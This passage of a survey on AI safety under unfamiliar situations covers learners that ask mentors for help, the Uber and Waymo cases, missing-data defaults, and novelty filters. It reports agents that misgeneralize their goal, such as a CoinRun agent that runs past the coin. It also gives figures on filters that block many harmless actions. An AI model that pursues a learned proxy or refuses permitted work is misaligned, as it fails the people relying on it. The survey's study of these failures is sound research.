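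Even with this assumption, a learner cannot in general avoid catastrophe if it asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks to zero, there are problems where the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is almost certain not to.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one right action out of two, and an answer in one section carries no information about any other. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and an L of 1, at least 9,000 sections never get an answer, and there the learner guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, which leaves it with a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

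The positive result requires that the learner can generalize from the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Suppose the mentor drives up every ramp below some slope and refuses all steeper ones. If the mentor drives up an 8-degree ramp, the robot can infer that a 6-degree ramp is acceptable too. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that a learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. For some classes, including slope cutoffs like this one, the situations must also not be concentrated too heavily in a few places. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

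### The familiarity rule

That algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a rule for unfamiliar situations. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows that the rule works with any learner that does well when mistakes are recoverable. The learner proposes an action, and the algorithm finds the stored state nearest to the current one in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance between the two states is greater than ε, the algorithm asks the mentor for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

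Suppose the mentor has driven up a 6-degree ramp and turned back at a 10-degree one, and ε is 1.5 degrees. If the learner proposes driving up a 7-degree ramp, the robot goes ahead, but if it proposes driving up a 9-degree one, the robot asks, because the nearest ramp the mentor drove up is 3 degrees away. The robot can turn back at the 9-degree ramp without asking, since the mentor turned back at a ramp only 1 degree steeper.

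A wrong action that passes this test adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe. A smaller ε lowers this limit but requires more questions. The algorithm also asks for help at random times so that the underlying learner keeps improving.

The 2025 paper uses the Heaven or Hell problem to show why outside help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart beforehand. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and that choice is permanent. No default value helps, because an optimistic default makes both actions look good and a pessimistic one makes both look bad.

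Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward of a learner with a mentor approaches the mentor's, even when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the robot. They start the robot and the mentor in the same state and compare what each earns from then on, so a robot that wrecks itself on its first ramp falls further behind on every later step. Cohen and Hutter's performance result uses a more lenient comparison, which starts both from whatever state the agent has reached, even if it has already wrecked itself.

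The algorithm can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements that describe a state. Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. With ten measurements, the bound falls to one question per 100 steps only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

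The rule also needs exact distances between states, which the paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. These distances can be based on any set of measurements in which similar states call for similar actions.

### Agents that ask too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the tests the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The mentor was a second network trained on the new layout, and it supplied an action whenever the agent asked.

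Asking for help improved the results even when the agent rarely did it. But an agent that asked when unsure which action to take mostly did so at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Using an anomaly detector on the agent's internal features to decide when to ask worked better, but no better than asking at random moments. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions work well because some of them come early, while the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin.

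They then trained a policy on the test levels themselves to find out how well an agent could time its requests for help. Given the game image, this policy asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. Given only the original agent's internal features, it asked less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent). The original agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because in training it could succeed just by running right. A warehouse robot that has driven only on level floors could similarly fail to represent slope, and then a familiarity rule based on its features wouldn't trigger at the ramp.

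The result for random asking held up in a larger comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, a policy trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method, so methods could get much better at choosing when to ask for help.

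However, asking at random does little to prevent a single irreparable step. A robot that asks on 10 per cent of its steps will start up the ramp without asking nine times out of ten. These benchmarks measure total reward, minus a penalty for asking in Danesh and colleagues' case, so a method can score well even if it fails to ask at the one step where it most needed help. The mentors in both studies were also programs, which answered immediately and did not tire as human mentors would.

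### Robotaxis and their mentors

Driverless taxis already ask people for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). He thought too many cars needed help at once and Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

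The theorems bound how many questions one learner asks over a long period, and they assume that the mentor always answers before the next step. They don't cover a fleet, where the same unfamiliar event can make hundreds of cars ask in the same minute. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If an answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants can keep up only while each car asks no more than about once every 21 minutes. That capacity may be plenty on an ordinary day but fall far short during a power cut.

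Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It described the old confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment. In effect, a car at a dark signal now relies on its own estimate instead of asking for help. This change is reasonable if the assistants nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often they did.

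A mentor can also be wrong, so asking for help at the right moment can still make a system less safe. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though no crash occurred. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also records that four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied.

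One possible safeguard is for the car to reject dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office, which investigated seven operators in the United States, reports that every company claimed its cars would do this, and that the Austin case casts doubt on the claim. The safeguard is also hard to reconcile with the reason for asking, because a car that can reliably recognise a wrong answer about a bus would have little need to ask.

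A wrong answer could do more harm under the familiarity rule, because the algorithm stores it and reuses it in similar states without asking again. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is poor. They reply that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the system without one. The 2025 paper concedes that a mentor may not always be available and proposes research on learning from bad but survivable experiences, as a person does after food poisoning.

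What people are asked to do also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never enter a dangerous situation may still fail to recognise one when watching a machine, so their mentor chooses the action. The assistant in the Austin case only answered a question about what the car had seen, and the human operator in the Uber crash had to notice the danger without being asked.

### A safe place to wait

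In the theory, asking for help takes no time, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres while it waits ten seconds for an answer. It has to ask well before it reaches the ramp or else stop, and stopping on the slope may tip the load. Markey's office found that the delay between cars and their remote helpers varies by company, which suggests that the industry has no agreed limit.

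Waiting cars can also be a hazard to others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could stop after an earthquake or during a fire. An analysis from CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

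Stopping to ask therefore carries its own risk, which the robot also has to estimate. At the foot of the ramp, it can base that estimate on thousands of stops on level floor, but it has no record of stopping on a slope, so its estimate for waiting halfway up is again a default value.

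## Documented failures of treating the unknown as safe

Some of the optimistic defaults behind documented failures were rules that people had written, and others emerged from training.

### The object called "other"

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the car classified her from moment to moment.

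The car's software used predicted paths in place of a risk estimate. It tracked every object its lidar, radar and cameras detected, predicted where the object would go and checked whether that path crossed the car's. The software in effect assigned zero risk to any object whose predicted path didn't cross the car's.

The prediction depended on the object's label, which could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The software assigned each vehicle a goal, such as continuing along its lane, and combined it with the vehicle's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", predicted that the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, though the software could extrapolate their movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

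Whenever an object's label changed, the software also discarded its tracking history. With only one position on record, the software could not calculate the object's speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stand still.

The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
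| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer round her |
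| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car had been travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) and hit the woman at 39 (63 km/h).

The sensors had collected enough data to predict the collision. The distances in the NTSB's report imply that the pedestrian was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the 4.1-metre-wide lane next to the car's. At her pace she would cross it in about 2.4 seconds and step into the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the car arrived, which matches the log's first record of her in that lane. Extending her earlier positions in a straight line would therefore have shown the danger while the car was still 74 metres away. The system limited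 its own braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop.

Each change of label thus reset the number of observations to zero, and the software then treated her as standing still. But the "other" label explains only part of the failure. It applied for at least 1.3 of the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, and on and off for another second. For most of the rest, the software wrongly classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, both familiar types of object, and often predicted that she would travel along the next lane. If the engineers had treated every "other" object as dangerous, the car might have reacted at 5.2 seconds and then stopped reacting at 4.2, when the label changed to vehicle. Keeping the earlier observations would have helped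 under every label.

Uber's software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators to watch for them.

### Why the car did not brake

Even after the software predicted a collision, it did not brake hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond the system's limits. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake up to its limit only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so by then, so the system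 planned only a gradual slowdown.

The delay was a second optimistic default, since the system treated a detected hazard as possibly false until it had confirmed it. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

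The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. The company had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing, probably while impaired by drugs. The rule for unknown objects was therefore one of several failures, any of which might have been harmless if another safeguard had worked.

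After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even if that would only soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the system recognised the woman at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. The replay doesn't show what changing the default alone would have done, because the new software also recognised her as a pedestrian.

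More caution could have caused more needless braking, which was Uber's reason for the delay. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on a 45-mile-per-hour road at night.

### Missing measurements that count as normal

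Intensive-care medicine has a similarly optimistic written default. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, and patients with higher totals, up to 24, are more likely to die. Doctors devised the formula, but researchers often use the score as an input to statistical models of mortality. If a test result is missing, the Sepsis-3 guidelines recommend assuming that the organ is working normally unless doctors know otherwise. A patient whose liver nobody has tested therefore gets the same liver score of 0 as one whose test was normal.

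*Missing data methods for intensive care unit SOFA scores* measured the effect of this rule. Of 3,789 patients who had spent at least four days on a ventilator at one American medical centre, only 50.9 per cent had all the measurements the score needs. Bilirubin, the liver test, was missing most often.

Among patients with complete records, each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of death by 1.21. If an untested liver would have scored 3, counting it as 0 understates the odds by a factor of 1.21³, or about 1.8. A patient with a 40 per cent chance of dying then appears to have a 27 per cent chance.

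The researchers drew samples of 1,000 complete records, deleted parts of the score for between 10 and 40 per cent of the patients, and filled the gaps in different ways. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. In nearly all settings, scoring the gaps as 0 made the link between the score and death look weaker than it was. In one setting, where 40 per cent of patients had gaps and those who died were more likely to have them, the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded the true figure of 1.21. Multiple imputation recovered the true figure by filling each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the patient's other data and combining the results.

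The simulation may exaggerate the harm. It deleted values more often from patients who died or had high scores, but in the hospital's real records, patients with missing values died less often than those with complete scores (27.3 per cent against 36.5 per cent). Doctors may skip a test because the organ seems to be working, and then 0 is a good guess. The comparison also favoured multiple imputation, which filled the gaps using each patient's eventual survival, information a doctor at the bedside would not have.

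*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found the opposite ranking. Its main method, which carried forward a patient's last known value and otherwise assumed a normal result, was better than multiple imputation at separating patients who died from those who survived, both for the original score and for its recent revision, SOFA-2. However, *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* had bilirubin results for only 63.4 per cent of its patients, and notes that counting the rest as normal probably underestimated how ill they were.

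Both findings can be right, because the best value for a missing test depends on why it is missing. The gap is weak evidence of health if a doctor judged the test unnecessary, but no evidence if the laboratory was closed or the patient had only just arrived. These studies show how the rule affects research, and none reports harm to a patient from it. Researchers still use the rule. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, for example, assigns 0 when there is no earlier value to carry forward.

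Missing data can also distort comparisons between versions of the score. Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026), in *SOFA-2 reclassification*, cites a large comparison in which 30.2 per cent of admissions had no usable breathing data for one version. If those gaps count as 0, some patients will appear healthier on one version than on the other for reasons unrelated to their lungs. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, the revision at least states explicitly which substitute measurement to use and when a missing coma assessment may count as normal.

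A hospital could also report that a score is missing instead of filling it in. A patient with 8 points from five organs and no result for the sixth has a total between 8 and 12. A doctor deciding whom to watch closely could use the 12, while a researcher describing the average patient might prefer a best guess.

### The model that rated asthma as protective

When a default is learned, the code contains no rule for an investigator to find. In simulations, researchers can check a model's predictions against the true outcome. This is how they discovered that agents forgot dangers they had learned to avoid and that a world model moved a car out of a hazard it had never entered. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can't test every prediction this way, because it would have to withhold treatment from some patients to see what happened.

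In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.)

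Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

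The models' training data included patients with asthma, but few or none who had gone without intensive care. In the safety critic's notation, the records contained outcomes for Q(asthma, intensive care), but the hospital needed Q(asthma, home). Treatment was not an input to the models, so they gave the same risk estimate for both.

Suppose that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die, and that among those with asthma the death rate is 5 per cent with intensive care and 25 per cent without it. If 95 per cent of the asthmatic patients in the records had intensive care, their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 25, or 6 per cent. A model trained on these records would rate them as safer than average, and its predictions would favour sending them home, where their risk is 25 per cent. More than 30 per cent of them would have to go without intensive care for their recorded death rate to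 exceed the average.

Most of the uncertainty signals in use would miss this error. Asthma was an ordinary entry in the records, so a detector that checks only a patient's features would not flag a patient with asthma as unfamiliar. The models in an ensemble trained on the same records would probably all predict low risk. A detector would also need the treatment the hospital was considering as an input, and would have to measure how rarely the records combine asthma with care at home.

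The project never used the neural networks on patients, so no patient came to harm. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could change its weight for asthma by hand.

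Each possible repair to the neural networks applies a different default to asthmatic patients. Relabelling them all as deaths would be a pessimistic default, which Caruana and colleagues note confuses receiving care with dying. Retraining without them would turn them into never-visited states, whose predicted risk nobody has chosen. Deleting the asthma entry would give them the same predicted risk as otherwise similar people. Caruana argued in 2017 that deleting such entries does not solve the problem. One possible reason is that other entries, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma.

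Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs of features

The model, trained and tested on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died, had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these two patterns.

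Each contribution averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can delete the one for asthma without shifting the predictions overall. Asthma then has no effect on the predicted risk, which still understates the risk for a patient who is sent home. A doctor could instead set a positive value, but would have to choose it by medical judgement because the records contain too few untreated patients to measure it.

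Caruana also points out that an insurer could use the uncorrected model. If hospitals continue to treat asthmatic patients aggressively, its prediction that fewer of them will die is correct. The prediction becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who receives that treatment.

### When zero means "not measured"

The pneumonia records also show how a model can learn from default values that people entered in its data. The people who compiled the records entered 0 for many measurements that nobody had taken or that staff had assumed to be normal, so 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0.

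No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. A new patient with a healthy measured rate of 75 would therefore be in a never-visited state. Caruana and colleagues say it isn't clear what risk the model should predict there. If a hospital used such a model with its patients' actual heart rates, most of the patients could fall into this gap.

The model learned to predict a lower risk of death when a patient had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who seem healthy. The lower estimate is reasonable as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. If a hospital ran short of test kits and stopped testing very ill patients, the model would lower their predicted risk too. A separate entry recording why the test is missing would let the model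 treat the two situations differently.

### Lava that the designer forgot

The pneumonia researchers questioned the asthma rule because it looked wrong when they read it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a danger that the designer never thought of. In its Lavaland simulation, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. On the test maps, 5 per cent of the squares are lava, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through them.

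In the simplest version, one of the robot's sensor readings identifies lava, but the reward weight on that reading is arbitrary. In a harder version, the robot sees only 50 numbers per square, and their typical values depend on the terrain. The designer trains a reward predictor on samples of dirt, grass and target, or trains a classifier to recognise those three and attaches a reward to each. Either system also returns a value for lava, which was not in the training samples, and the classifier may label it as target. The estimator predicts reward, so its untested value for lava can make a deadly square look neutral or attractive.

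Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour on the training maps:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

Here φ describes what the robot typically drives over on the training maps when it follows the written reward, w · φ is how good that behaviour is by the true weights, and β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0 and the weight on lava doesn't affect w · φ. The designer would have written the same reward whether they hated lava or loved it, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, while it becomes fairly sure about grass.

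The robot then needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Suppose each square of dirt costs 0.1, the straight route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. These are the totals for three possible lava weights:

| True value of lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| −3 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.73 | −0.8 |
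| Worst case | −3.4 | −0.8 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the straight route, even though it has an estimate of its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise worst-case reward, which makes it take the detour.

In the experiments, this robot entered lava less often than the one that followed the written reward. It also did better in a version where lava looked like the target to one set of sensors and like grass to another. When the designer had trained the reward directly on the 50 numbers, the results were about as good as in the simple version. When a classifier first converted the numbers into terrain types, every method did worse, because the classifier labeled some lava as an ordinary terrain type before the robot could reason about it.

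Worst-case planning needs a reference point. If the starting position is set to zero and everything else is uncertain, the robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing each route with the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps still had routes similar to those in training. Without such a route, the robot would have to choose between unfamiliar options.

The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. If the measurements were the red, green and blue values of each square, a weighted sum probably couldn't describe what the designer wants. The robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

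### Asking about the trap before deployment

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tested a way to ask users about an agent's behavior in advance. In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It learns its reward from a user who labels each movement as good, unsafe or neutral. During training the agent starts close to the goal, so it rarely comes near the trap. In the test it starts at the upper right and has to go around the trap.

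Reddy and colleagues first collected labels in two ordinary ways, using one agent that tried to maximise its reward and another that moved at random. In both cases the user labelled only what the agent had done. The learned reward models did not identify the trap and rated movement up and to the right, past the goal, as good, because they had extended a trend from the familiar corner across the whole square. In the test, these agents failed 75 per cent of the time and never reached the goal safely.

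Reddy and colleagues' own method, ReQueST, invents situations and asks the user about them. It first learns a model of how the environment behaves, then searches for a sequence of states and actions τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

The second term measures how realistic the sequence is, and λ sets the weight of that term. J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J(τ), which score a sequence by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about it, how high its predicted reward is, how low its predicted reward is, or how much it differs from sequences already labelled. Searching for high predicted reward can expose dangerous behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as success.

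With these questions, the reward model learned to classify all the unsafe states as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap in the test. The reward model started with a small set of labelled demonstrations, and the rest of its labels came from imagined movements. However, the environment model needs real experience, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting it may involve visiting unsafe states. They suggest reusing the environment model for many later tasks, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

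The navigation task suits the method unusually well. Each state is just a position, so any generated position makes sense to the user, and the researchers set λ to 0 so that ReQueST's questions could cover places the agent could hardly reach in training. The task is designed so that the method should fail if every question must describe a feasible movement from the training start. In an image-based car-racing game, the method worked best when sequences had to be feasible, because generated images can be hard to interpret. Similarly, if a warehouse robot knows only level aisles, its engineers might not recognise the ramp in a picture it generates. The users in these experiments were also programs that always gave the correct label.

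A filter that marked unfamiliar states as failures would have kept the ordinary agents from relying on the trend they had learned. But it would also have rejected every available move, because the agents started the test in an unfamiliar corner.

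## How often novelty signals miss danger and how often they block harmless actions

The cautious views work well only if a system can tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. Without that ability, a robot has to either avoid every unfamiliar ramp, including the safe ones, or drive up all of them, including those that would tip it over.

Most states are safe, so even a low rate of needless refusals adds up, as it does with a detector's false alarms. Suppose the warehouse robot meets 10,000 states in a day and 10 of them are unsafe. Suppose also that its filter refuses 95 per cent of the unsafe states and accepts 93 per cent of the safe ones, as UNISafe did on the simulated car. The filter then stops nine or ten hazards and about 700 harmless actions (7 per cent of 9,990), so about one refusal in 75 concerns a real hazard.

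| Unsafe states in 10,000 | Hazards stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 699 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 693 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 630 | 60% |

Laboratory tests usually contain many hazards, so they resemble the last row more than the first. The filter would have to accept 99.9 per cent of the safe states for half of its refusals in the first row to be right.

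Whether 700 needless refusals are too many depends on what the robot does after each one. If it takes a 30-second detour, it loses about 37 minutes for every hazard it avoids, which is minor compared with a wreck or an injury. If it asks a person, that person gets about 700 questions a day and should answer "go ahead" to nearly all of them.

Many novelty detectors raise frequent false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the abnormal steps, the best detector on average also flagged 38 per cent of the normal ones, and the worst flagged 81 per cent. Noise in the sensor readings was easy to detect without any false alarms, but when the readings arrived late, even the best detector flagged 85 per cent of normal steps. For one type of change in the lander's dynamics, the same detector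 flagged 17 per cent of normal steps when the change was strong and 70 per cent when it was slight. The researchers needed the abnormal steps themselves to set these thresholds.

### One detector, two opposite errors

Cao and Bansal found in *When World Models Lie* that UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar steps as failures, can flag too few steps on one task and too many on another.

In the first task, a simulated car has to avoid obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained its world model on 1,500 runs over ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's warning is based on disagreement between several networks, but all of them had learned the ordinary speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement score stayed below the warning threshold until the car crashed. Across the whole map, the score was no higher inside the zone than outside. Disagreement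 never rose in this task, whereas Berger and colleagues had found that it can fade during a long prediction.

The car's position, heading and action were all familiar, and only the result had changed. The same could happen in a warehouse if somebody polished the floor of an aisle that a robot has used thousands of times. A detector that scores only the state and the action would have little evidence of either change.

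The car also crashed with another filter, ACoFi, which adjusts its safety threshold when the critic's estimate differs from the critic's training target. Both values came from the same wrong world model, so they could match while the car headed for the obstacle.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 failed. Cao and Bansal then made its predictions less accurate by changing how much time each predicted step covers and by giving the model camera images that were two or four steps old.

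Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters but often left the task unfinished. Its score kept crossing the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more often here because the images, movements and contacts are more varied than in the car task.

Missing a danger is worse than blocking a harmless action, because a robot arm that stalls can try again but can't undo knocking over a vase. This supports using UNISafe where failures would do serious harm, although a robot that stalls in unfamiliar states may never collect the data that would show its risk estimates were too pessimistic.

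### Sizing the worst case by observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures how wrong the world model has recently been. At each step the model predicts the next latent state ẑ, and the next camera image then gives the state z that the robot actually reached. The error is the distance between them, e = ‖z − ẑ‖. The filter keeps a record of these errors and derives a radius q from them. It then judges the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the new prediction:

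V̄(ẑ) = the lowest V(z) with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

The cap q_max comes from held-out runs and stops the search from reaching states that make no physical sense.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip and it ends up 15 centimetres further along than predicted. For the next step, the filter checks every position within about 15 centimetres of the prediction. The predicted position has a safety value of 0.3, but another, at the edge of a loading dock, has a value of −0.1, so the filter hands control to the backup policy. If recent errors had been only 1 centimetre, the filter would have let the robot continue.

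The radius also adjusts after each new error. In the experiments, it started at the 80th percentile of recorded errors, so that about one error in five should exceed it. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each error inside lowers it by one. If errors suddenly grow, the radius grows within a few steps.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often prediction errors can exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, it guarantees that in at least 95 per cent of 100-step runs, errors exceed the radius on no more than 47 per cent of steps. For very long runs, the 47 per cent falls to 30 per cent. The proof doesn't bound the number of accidents, and like UNISafe's guarantee, it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

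On the ordinary arm task, this filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When the researchers disturbed the world model, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, which detects only recorded kinds of failure. More of its runs also ended unfinished, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

The hardware test used a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers took 120 recorded throws, half of which had missed, and replayed each one with four different filters, which makes 480 runs. The recordings covered three conditions:

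- **Ordinary throws.** All four filters rescued a significant number of the throws that had missed.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan.** LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few misses. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, and UNISafe did so because it recognised the jerk as unfamiliar.
- **Camera images ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second.** The next best filter rescued only half as many throws as the new one. Old images still look familiar, so UNISafe's score stayed low.

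The researchers also counted how many of the good throws still succeeded with each filter. However, a replay follows a fixed list of actions, so UNISafe could not stall here as it had in simulation.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the new filter is reactive, becoming more cautious only after a prediction has been wrong. On a wet ramp, the first large error comes when the wheels slip, and by then braking may no longer help. The filter starts each run with the widest radius, which gives some protection in the first steps. But if the robot has just crossed a long level aisle where every prediction was accurate, the radius will be small when the robot reaches the ramp.

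### Alarms judged by the accidents they could prevent

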